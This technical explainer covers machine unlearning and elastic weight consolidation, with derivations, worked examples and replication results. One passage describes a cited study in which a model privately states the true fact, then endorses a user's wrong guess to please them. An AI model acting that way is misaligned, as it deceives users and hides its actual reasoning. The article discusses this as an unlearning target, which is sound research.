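# Elastic weight consolidation and targeted unlearning: removing specific behaviours from a trained network without catastrophic forgetting

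## What it means to make a trained network forget

Machine unlearning changes a trained neural network so that it loses one chosen thing, such as a person's records or a dangerous skill, and keeps the rest, without training a new network from scratch. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a technique from 2016, was designed to prevent forgetting. It adds a penalty that keeps a network's important weights near their old values while the network learns something new. EWC is relevant to unlearning because removing a behaviour usually means training the network further, which can ruin abilities that were meant to be kept.

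### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network takes in numbers, which might represent the pixels of a photograph or the word fragments in a sentence, and turns them into other numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights and outputs a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Information about chemistry or French grammar is spread across many of these weights, so there is no single entry for "Paris" that an engineer could look up and delete.

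The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on some examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the fragment of text that came next. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

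Fine-tuning repeats the training loop on an already trained network, using a smaller and more specialised dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss function.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of a network's existing abilities when it is trained on something else. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits the discovery to two papers from around 1990, by McCloskey and Cohen and by Ratcliff. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within one to five learning trials, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network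 got every old sum wrong. In a similar experiment in 1959, people learned pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learned new pairs, and they forgot the old ones gradually.

Training a network on a new task can make it forget an old one because the tasks share weights. The sums 1+3 and 2+3, for example, use the same connections. The gradient of the new task's loss contains no term for the old task, so training moves the shared weights in whatever direction lowers the new loss, regardless of the effect on the old answers. French attributes most of the forgetting to this overlap, since training on one task disturbs another more when the two have more internal units in common. Reducing the overlap reduces forgetting, but it also limits the network's ability to generalise to examples it has not seen, which depends on the same sharing.

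Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gave the same diagnosis for deep networks. They also noted that the problem disappears when training mixes examples from both tasks, because the gradient then accounts for both. They proposed EWC for cases where the old examples are no longer available.

Forgetting is less severe in current language models than the older literature suggests, at least in ordinary use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to individual questions before and after post-training, using nearly 30 combinations of model and training recipe and 12 public benchmarks. It counted the questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number that lucky guessing would produce. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with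 spikes in questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models tended to forget less. However, these results offer only weak reassurance about unlearning, because the recipes aim to add abilities, while unlearning pushes a model away from something it does well.

### What people want a network to lose

Requests to forget come in three kinds, and they are different enough that a method which satisfies one can be useless for another.

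Someone may want to remove the influence of particular training examples. For example, a customer might ask a company to erase her records after it has trained a model on them. She wants the company to undo whatever difference those records made to the weights.

The target may also be a body of knowledge or a skill. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster as one of its test topics. A model learns such facts from many documents, and nobody has a list of them.

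A behavioural tendency is an unusual target for unlearning because no particular string of text embodies it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) describes a model that correctly names Filton as the site of Concorde's assembly when asked neutrally. When instructed to please a user who has guessed wrong, the same model restates the truth in its private reasoning and then endorses the wrong guess. Unlearning has to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer while preserving the fact, and training can't do this by lowering the probability of a particular string.

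Researchers disagree about which of these targets should be called "unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose calling the removal of given examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for concepts and behaviours. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset and using other words, such as "suppression" or "alignment", for the rest. In common usage, "unlearning" still covers all three targets.

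People want trained networks to forget things for several reasons. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read it as applying to models trained on that data, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still open to debate. Copyright holders object when models reproduce their work, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Some developers also want to remove knowledge that would help a malicious user build weapons or break into computers.

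### Forget sets and retain sets

An unlearning algorithm needs a forget set, the examples that represent what the model must forget, and usually a retain set, the examples that represent what it must keep. In the customer's case, both are easy to define. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the part that holds her records, then $F$ is the forget set and the rest, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set.

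When the target is knowledge or behaviour, someone has to construct a sample of it to use as the forget set. Peleg and colleagues wrote questions on 25 facts about each topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The questions need never have appeared in the training data, so the choice of examples is itself a source of error. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and Allouah (2026) consider a requester who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or a book but does not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates the model learned it from. When they built forget sets by matching words and phrases, the unlearned models often still reproduced the work. A forget set tailored to the test stopped the reproduction almost completely but also damaged other content.

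The retain set is harder still to define, because "everything else the model knows" is open-ended. In practice it is another sample, and a method protects what the sample covers. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set therefore defines the effective forget set. If the word "Challenger" appears only in the examples to forget, nothing in training protects the model's other associations with that word.

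### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose the company threw its model away and trained a new one on $D \setminus F$. The customer's records could not have influenced the new weights, because they were not used in training. This retrained model is therefore the usual standard of comparison, and classical unlearning aims to produce a model indistinguishable from it with a small fraction of the computation.

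"Indistinguishable" needs some care. Two training runs on identical data give slightly different weights, because the starting values and the order of the batches are random, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearned model and $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$ for the retrained one. A common definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, requires that for every set $S$ of possible weight settings

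$$\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at zero the distributions are identical. Larger values allow more slack.

Under this definition, a model can unlearn successfully and still answer correctly on parts of the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a shape classifier with a forget set of two circles and one star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because the remaining data contains plenty of others, and fails only on the star, because few other stars remain. This is the right result if the request was to delete those three examples, but not if it was to remove the concept of a circle, which the model still has. Yoon and colleagues warn that a model that refuses every question scores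 zero on the forget set, which counts as perfect, but may be further from the retrained model than one that gives half-right answers.

The standard for forgetting, a model retrained without the deleted data, is expensive to produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. A developer could collect deletion requests and retrain once for the whole batch, but would have to pay for retraining again with each new batch. Researchers avoid this expense by working at a smaller scale. The benchmark TOFU uses facts about invented authors, which a model learns only through fine-tuning, so producing a reference model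 that never saw some of the authors takes one more round of fine-tuning. Other well-known benchmarks, including the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, have no retrained model for comparison.

A developer who could afford to retrain a network would still not know exactly which data to leave out to remove a concept or behaviour. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. If the developer drops only the copyrighted images of the character that it can find, photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain, but dropping everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. It is even harder to identify the documents that taught a model a behaviour such as flattery. Triantafillou and colleagues define the ideal as a model trained without *any* example of the behaviour, but concede that specifying all those examples may be impossible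 in practice, and that some general capabilities have no natural set of examples behind them.

The standard can be out of reach even when the forget set is perfectly specified. Developers train language models in stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of those stages affects the result of unlearning. Its proof concerns linear regression. Two models learn the same datasets in opposite orders and then undergo the same unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set step by step. After enough steps, the squared gap between their predictions grows at least as fast as $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is a positive constant. Because this growth is exponential, the models cannot both stay close to one retrained reference. In experiments on language models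 with 1 to 14 billion weights, unlearning reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by amounts that varied by more than 20% with the order of earlier training. The argument covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it does not apply to methods that also use retained data, which is one good reason to have a retain set.

### Too little and too much

Unlearning can fail in two ways, which Peleg and colleagues call under-forgetting and over-forgetting. Their tests on a Llama model with 3 billion weights illustrate both.

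Under-forgetting occurs when the target information survives unlearning and a different wording can bring it out. After unlearning the Challenger disaster with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the examples it should forget, a model gave correct answers for only 4% of the facts when asked directly. When the researchers reversed the questions, so that the fact appeared in the question and the shuttle was the answer, it gave correct answers for 100% of them.

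Another method, GradDiff, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. It hid the facts much better but did more harm to other knowledge. Accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on unrelated general knowledge, and from 36% to 6% on questions that only shared the form of the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Hiding the target facts and preserving other knowledge tend to conflict, though better training examples eased the conflict for most of the methods in the study.

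### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer answers questions about the Challenger disaster may have lost the facts or may still contain them. Suppression keeps the target out of the model's outputs but leaves it in the weights. Removal eliminates it from the weights, so the network would have to learn it again. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate grade, in which the internal traces are weaker but still present. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more strictly, for taking data out before training or for methods proven to produce a similar result, and they class most of what developers do to generative models as suppression.

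Questioning a network cannot show whether it has lost knowledge or only stopped expressing it, but training it further can. French describes an early test in which Hetherington and Seidenberg timed how long a network took to relearn material it had apparently forgotten. It often relearned the material very quickly, so the old knowledge had not really gone, although later work found cases where the loss was more severe. Researchers now apply relearning tests to unlearned language models, and the supposedly missing knowledge often comes back quickly.

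Suppressing a behaviour may be good enough for many purposes if the weights stay on a company's servers and users can only type prompts. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, which may bring the behaviour back. If a law requires deleting the training data's influence, suppressing outputs about the data is probably not enough to comply, even if the suppression is reliable.

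These definitions of forgetting do not fit behavioural tendencies well. A model trained out of flattery should still know where Concorde was assembled, so asking it that factual question does not show whether the tendency has been removed from the weights. A test should check whether pressure from a user still leads the model to give a false answer and, if it does not, whether a little further training restores that behaviour.

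## How elastic weight consolidation protects old abilities

Suppose a network has learned task A and must now learn task B without the data for task A. EWC holds each weight near its old value, more strongly the more performance on task A depends on it. Holding every weight equally strongly would also protect A, but would leave little freedom to learn B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected EWC to work because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so one that solves task B probably lies close to the one already found for task A. They also drew on research in mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow larger and stay that way through later learning, and erasing those connections erases the skill. In EWC, the counterpart of an enlarged connection is a weight that later training can hardly move.

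### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

A classifier gives a probability to every possible answer. For training data $\mathcal{D}$, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is the joint probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to all the correct answers. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so weights that lower the loss make the data more probable.

Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about the weights:

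$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, is how plausible each setting of the weights was before anyone saw the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the posterior, $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$, is how plausible it is afterwards.

Now suppose the data comes in two parts, $\mathcal{D}_A$ and then $\mathcal{D}_B$, which are independent once the weights are known. The posterior after task A then serves as the prior for task B. In logarithms,

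$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\mathcal{D}_A).$$

The left side accounts for all the data. On the right, the first term is minus the ordinary loss on task B, and the second contains all the information from task A. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as $\log p(\mathcal{D}_B)$, a harmless error that Huszár (2017) corrected in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*.) A learner that carried the whole posterior from one task to the next would forget nothing.

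No computer can store that posterior for a real network, because it gives a plausibility to every possible combination of weights. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, by means of the Laplace approximation. Let $\theta^*_A$ be the weights at the end of training on task A. If training has reached a minimum, the slope of $-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A)$ is zero there, and a Taylor expansion around that point starts with a quadratic term:

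$$-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A).$$

The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move away from $\theta^*_A$. A small change to a weight can badly hurt performance on task A if the loss curves sharply in that direction, but the weight can change a lot with little effect if the loss is nearly flat.

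The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and so ignores any interaction between weights. It estimates that diagonal with the Fisher information,

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]\quad\text{at } \theta=\theta^*_A,$$

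where $x$ is an input from task A and $y$ is an answer sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities. If a small change to weight $i$ would shift those probabilities a lot, $F_i$ is large.

It may seem odd that a squared first derivative can replace a second derivative. The reason is that probabilities add up to one. Differentiating $\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)=1$ with respect to $\theta_i$ gives $\sum_y p\,\partial_i\log p = 0$, and differentiating again gives

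$$\sum_y p\left[(\partial_i \log p)^2 + \partial_i^2\log p\right] = 0.$$

The average squared gradient therefore equals the average curvature of $-\log p$. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (Aich, 2021) uses this identity to avoid computing the Hessian. The Fisher information requires only gradients, which training already computes, and it is never negative.

One adjustment remains. If task A had $N_A$ training examples and the network predicts them almost perfectly, the curvature of the total loss is about $N_A F_i$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced $N_A$ with a number $\lambda$ that the developer chooses, and they left out the original prior. Flipping the signs to turn log-probabilities back into losses gives the EWC loss:

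$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda F_i\,d_i^{\,2}, \qquad\text{where } d_i = \theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $i$ runs over all the weights. Weight $i$ had the value $\theta^*_{A,i}$ at the end of task A and now has the value $\theta_i$, so it has moved by $d_i$. Its estimated importance to task A is $F_i$. A larger $\lambda$ makes task A matter more relative to task B.

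The gradient of the penalty for a single weight is $\lambda F_i d_i$, so the pull back towards the old value grows in proportion to $d_i$, the distance moved. The word "elastic" comes from this resemblance to a spring, with $\lambda F_i$ as the stiffness. Huszár describes the penalty as a stand-in for task A's loss that is correct close to the old weights, so minimising the sum of the penalty and the new task's loss imitates training on both tasks together. How well it does so depends on the Fisher estimate, which has its own faults.

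### The steps of the algorithm

1. Train the network on task A in the ordinary way until the loss stops falling.
2. Save a copy of the weights, $\theta^*_A$.
3. Run examples from task A through the network. For each one, compute the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, square every entry, and average the squares over the examples. The result is $F$.
4. Discard the data for task A.
5. Train on task B, adding the penalty to the loss at every step.

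EWC stores each weight's current value, old value and importance, and the storage needed does not depend on how much data task A had. The computation grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of training examples, so EWC can run on networks far too large for methods that invert a full matrix.

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy across old and new tasks. This requires some held-out examples from task A, even though the method is meant for situations in which task A's data is no longer available.

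### A worked example with two weights

Take a network with only two weights. Training on task A left them at $(1, 1)$, with Fisher values $F = (10,\ 0.1)$, so the first weight matters a hundred times as much to task A as the second. The loss on task B is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, which is lowest at $(0, 0)$. Task B therefore pulls both weights equally hard towards zero. With $\lambda=1$, the EWC loss is

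$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(\theta_1-1)^2 + 0.1(\theta_2-1)^2\right].$$

Setting each derivative to zero gives $\theta_i = \lambda F_i/(1+\lambda F_i)$. The first weight ends at $10/11 \approx 0.909$ and the second at $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.091$. The important weight has hardly moved, while the unimportant one has moved almost all the way to the best value for task B.

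The table compares this penalty with others. The old-task loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[10(\theta_1-1)^2+0.1(\theta_2-1)^2]$, which is zero at the old optimum. The uniform penalty has strength 5.05 on both weights, the average of 10 and 0.1.

| Penalty | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform, 5.05 | (0.835, 0.835) | 0.138 | 0.697 |
| EWC, $\lambda=0.1$ | (0.500, 0.010) | 1.299 | 0.125 |
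| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | (0.909, 0.091) | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| EWC, $\lambda=10$ | (0.990, 0.500) | 0.013 | 0.615 |

At $\lambda=1$, EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks. Changing the strength of the uniform penalty would not let it match EWC on both. Matching EWC's old-task loss of 0.083 would require a uniform strength of about 6.8, at which the new-task loss would be 0.76. Changing $\lambda$ in EWC trades loss on one task against loss on the other, and no value brings both to zero, because the two losses are minimised by different weights.

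This example is favourable to EWC because the old-task loss is exactly quadratic and the two weights do not interact, which makes both the Laplace approximation and the diagonal approximation exact. In a real network, both hold only roughly, and they become less accurate as the weights move further from their old-task values.

### Handwritten digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues posted their paper in 2016, and the journal PNAS published it in 2017. Its first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each task, the researchers picked a random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. Every scrambled version is as hard as the original for a fully connected network, because the network's design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. But each version needs different weights.

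They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three of these tasks in turn. With plain training, the network became less accurate on the first task as it learned the later ones. A uniform penalty slowed this decline considerably, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly because the penalty also restricted changes to weights that the first task barely used. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones. On a longer sequence, its error rate rose only modestly. Earlier attempts, which relied on careful tuning and standard techniques such as dropout (switching off random units during training), had given reasonable results on at most two scrambled versions.

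The researchers also asked whether EWC had divided the network into separate compartments, one for each task. They compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of tasks in a network with six hidden layers. If two tasks have high Fisher values on the same weights, they share those weights. When the tasks differed only in a scrambled 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, they shared weights throughout the network. When the scrambled square measured 26 by 26, almost the whole image, the tasks overlapped little in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output. This makes sense, since the inputs now had little in common but the ten possible answers were the same. Learning a new task can therefore call for changes to weights that EWC is protecting for an old one, even when the two tasks' inputs look nothing alike.

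A replication confirmed the direction of these results but not their size. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), whose paper shares the original's title, trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on three scrambled versions of MNIST. They set the penalty strength to 0.01 for the uniform penalty and 10,000 or 20,000 for EWC. In their preliminary tuning, plain training and the uniform penalty both reached about 95% accuracy on validation data. EWC retained the first task better than either method, though it sometimes did slightly worse on later tasks, and it did not match the accuracy Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported.

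The advantage was narrower still on a sequence of ten scrambled tasks, where EWC did significantly better than plain training only on the first task and average performance was similar. The gap was wider when the tasks were digits rotated by different angles, which were harder for the networks to retain. Loke and colleagues wondered whether the original results had depended on undisclosed training tricks. Their limited computing power for tuning and their use of batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs, could also explain the difference. They added batch normalisation because the original paper did not make clear whether it was used. Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code and did not describe their implementation well, as *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) points out, so nobody can settle the question by rerunning the original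 program.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more on long sequences of tasks. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) used a close relative of EWC to train a network on 50 scrambled versions of MNIST. The network was deliberately small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. At $\lambda=1$ it learned the latest task well but lost accuracy on the first. At $\lambda=100$ it retained its accuracy on the first task but could not learn new ones well. With a diagonal matrix like EWC's, they found no setting that worked equally well for the first and latest tasks. A richer matrix that included interactions between weights in the same layer did much better, averaging over 90% accuracy across all 50 tasks.

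### Atari games

Scrambled digits are an easy test, because every task has the same form and the same ten answers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore tried EWC on Atari video games, using a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate from the screen image how many points each joystick move will eventually bring. Each experiment used ten games, chosen at random from 19 that a network could play at human level when trained on that game alone. The network played one game for a long stretch, moved on to another, and sometimes came back to a game it had played before.

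For each of the ten games, a score of 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Without EWC the total never reached 1, because the network forgot how to play each game as it learned the next. With EWC it learned to play several games, but its total was still lower than that of ten separate networks, each trained on a single game. The researchers suspected that the Fisher estimate had marked some weights as unimportant when they were not.

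Other features of this experiment also helped to preserve old abilities. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, each game had its own small set of adjustable parameters, and the system kept a store of recent play for every game it recognised. The system also returned to old games, which gave it a chance to recover what it had lost. The comparison with agents that had no penalty still shows that EWC contributed a lot, but forgetting was easier to avoid here than in a setting where each task appears once and its data is then unavailable.

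Protection also slowed new learning. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, trained networks on six Atari games and measured how well each learned its latest game. After one to five earlier games, a network under EWC reached only 50% to 55% of the score of a network trained on the latest game alone, because the accumulated penalties left its weights too little freedom to change. Plain fine-tuning reached 98% to 125%. The same researchers found that a variant of EWC benefited from earlier learning on a series of 3D mazes, which resembled each other far more than the games did. This fits EWC's assumption that a good solution to the new task lies near the old one. The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* (2026) likewise reports that methods of this family break down as tasks become more misaligned.

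### Learning a third task

The derivation above covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, which means adding one penalty centred on $\theta^*_A$ and another centred on $\theta^*_B$:

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_{A,i}(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2 + F_{B,i}(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i})^2\right].$$

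Huszár objected that keeping penalties around both $\theta^*_A$ and $\theta^*_B$ counts task A twice. The first penalty was already pulling the weights towards $\theta^*_A$ during training on task B, so $\theta^*_B$ is a compromise between the two tasks. Adding the penalty around $\theta^*_A$ again gives task A more influence than the data justifies.

A network with one weight shows the effect. Let tasks A, B and C have the losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$, $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which are lowest at 0, 3 and 3. Training on all three together would put the weight at the average, 2. In sequence, with $\lambda=1$ and a Fisher value of 1 for each task, task A leaves the weight at 0 and task B moves it to 1.5. Under the summed penalties, training on task C minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-1.5)^2$. The minimum is again 1.5, so task C does not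 move the weight. Task A has half of the total influence on the final weight, task B a sixth and task C a third.

Huszár's remedy comes from applying the Laplace approximation again after task B, this time to the combined posterior. This gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, whose stiffness is the sum of all the Fisher values so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\lambda_A F_{A,i}+\lambda_B F_{B,i}\right)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i})^2.$$

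In the one-weight example, the penalty becomes $\tfrac12\cdot 2(\theta-1.5)^2$, and the weight moves to 2, the correct value. The developer can also discard the older weights and keep one running sum of Fisher values, so storage no longer grows with the number of tasks.

The dispute reached PNAS in February 2018. Huszár (2018), in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, argued that the summed penalties are inconsistent with Bayes' rule from the third task onwards, and showed this on linear regression. He granted that the inconsistency might do no harm in practice. His earlier note had explained that a developer who tunes $\lambda$ separately for each task can offset the bias without noticing. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, conceded that the two penalties differ beyond two tasks, but argued that his assumptions hold in toy regressions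 and not in complex tasks, where it may be better to leave each penalty centred on the point where its Fisher values were computed. They wanted experiments to settle the question.

Huszár is right about the mathematics, but the reply raises a valid concern about real networks. Fisher values describe the curvature at one point, so moving the centre of the penalty applies them somewhere they weren't measured. Even so, the single penalty has mostly done better in experiments. In Ritter and colleagues' tests on 50 scrambled versions of MNIST, it kept accuracy higher than separate penalties did, especially with a diagonal matrix.

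Schwarz and colleagues developed the single penalty into a method that they called online EWC. They added a number $\gamma$, slightly below 1, that shrinks the old Fisher values each time a new task arrives. After task $t$ the running total becomes

$$F^*_t = \gamma F^*_{t-1} + F_t.$$

They also rescaled each task's Fisher values to a common size, because tasks on which the network assigns very high probability to its choices would otherwise get more protection than the rest.

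The researchers compared EWC with online EWC on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters, learned one after another. After one pass through the alphabets, average accuracy was 67.3% for EWC and 70.0% for online EWC, against 26.2% for plain fine-tuning and 88.3% for separate networks. After five passes, EWC reached 76.0% with 11.1 million parameters, and online EWC reached 79.2% with 446,000. The original EWC's separate penalties preserved older tasks better in one setting, where a very small network got only 500 or 1,000 training steps on each scrambled MNIST task. This gives some support to the view that Huszár's argument depends on training having converged.

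Both versions remain in use. *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) gives the formula with one penalty for each earlier task, while *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* uses the online version.

Online EWC is also the first version with forgetting built in. With $\gamma=0.95$, the setting for the alphabets, the first alphabet's Fisher values have shrunk to about 8% of their original strength by the time the network reaches the fiftieth. Schwarz and colleagues wanted this because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. But $\gamma$ reduces protection according to a task's age and cannot target a single task, because the running sum combines the Fisher values of all tasks. Huszár's note includes a version that keeps a separate penalty for each dataset, with corrected centres to avoid double counting, so a developer can drop one penalty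 and keep the others. Dropping a penalty does not erase the task, because the weights stay where they are until further training moves them. Using EWC to remove a task therefore also requires an objective that pushes the network away from it.

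## Where the estimate of weight importance goes wrong

EWC can protect an old ability only if it identifies the weights behind that ability. It takes its importance scores from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which ignores interactions between weights. It also measures those scores at one setting of the weights, then uses them to predict the loss at other settings. Both shortcuts cause errors, and the usual ways of computing the Fisher information add more. Several fixes appeared in 2025 and 2026, and most of them change that computation.

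### Interactions between weights

Suppose the old task depends only on the sum of two weights. If they move by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the old loss rises by $\tfrac12(d_1+d_2)^2$. EWC uses a diagonal matrix, which has no entry for the pair, so it predicts a rise of $\tfrac12(d_1^2+d_2^2)$ instead. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the old loss unchanged, but EWC predicts a rise of 1. Raising both by 1 increases the loss by 2, but EWC still predicts 1. The penalty discourages some harmless changes and is too small for some harmful ones, and the shortfall grows as more weights act together.

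De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, measured the diagonal's error on a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough to compute the full Fisher matrix. On a scale where 1 means two matrices are proportional, the diagonal scored about 0.09 against the full matrix, while a matrix that treats all weights alike scored 0.01. Using the diagonal still reduced forgetting compared with plain training.

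The mismatch can be even larger. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images from noise by removing it step by step. In a small one, the diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0, about the same as a matrix of zeros would give.

### Curvature that goes out of date

The quadratic penalty approximates the old task's loss near the old weights, but training on a new task can move the weights far from those values. De Haan and colleagues compared a fixed full Fisher matrix with their own method, which updates the interactions between weights during training. Loss on the old task rose about equally with both methods, but accuracy fell less with theirs. They suspect the fixed matrix had become outdated. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small experiment and the methods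 also differ in other ways.

The same researchers think no importance estimate can solve a problem in class-incremental learning, where a network must choose among all the classes it has learned without being told which task an image belongs to. Training on each image from the new task lowers the outputs for the old classes by an amount that depends on the image. EWC's penalty depends only on the current weights, so it cannot cancel an effect that varies between images. On MNIST digits split into five tasks of two digits each, EWC finished with 19.8% accuracy, against 19.3% for plain training and 98.2% for training on all the tasks at once. Their method reached 51.4%, but it needs many passes through the network for every update and does not scale well to larger networks.

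### The perturbation test

Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their importance scores directly. They trained a network on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights, and recorded how its score changed as the noise grew. They compared three kinds of noise:

- Uniform noise was equally strong on every weight.
- Inverse-Fisher noise was strongest on the weights with low importance, which imitates the changes that EWC permits.
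- Null-space noise affected only the weights that, according to the Fisher values, had no influence on the output at all.

In every game tested, the network tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise, so the Fisher values do contain information about importance. But null-space noise did as much damage as inverse-Fisher noise, when it should have done none. The researchers concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant, and they called its reliance on an estimate at a single point "a significant weakness".

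A gradient of zero shows only that a tiny change has no effect. For example, many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If a unit outputs zero on all the old data, the weights leading into it have zero gradients and zero Fisher values, but a large enough change to those weights can switch the unit on for that data.

### Four ways to compute the Fisher information

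A weight's Fisher value is the average of its squared gradients over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities, but researchers who use EWC rarely describe how they compute that average. Gido van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* compares the methods they use.

The exact version computes a gradient for every possible answer to every example and weights the squared gradients by the network's probabilities for those answers. The sampled version draws one answer per example from those probabilities, which takes less compute and is still correct on average. The empirical version uses the correct answer from the training data instead. The batched version does too, but it averages the gradients of many examples before squaring, so gradients with opposite signs can cancel. If two examples have gradients of $+3$ and $-3$ on some weight, the average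 of the squares is 9, but the batched version gives 0.

The batched version is probably the most common, because PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, normally returns gradients combined over a batch. Avalanche and PyCIL, popular libraries for continual learning, both use the batched version.

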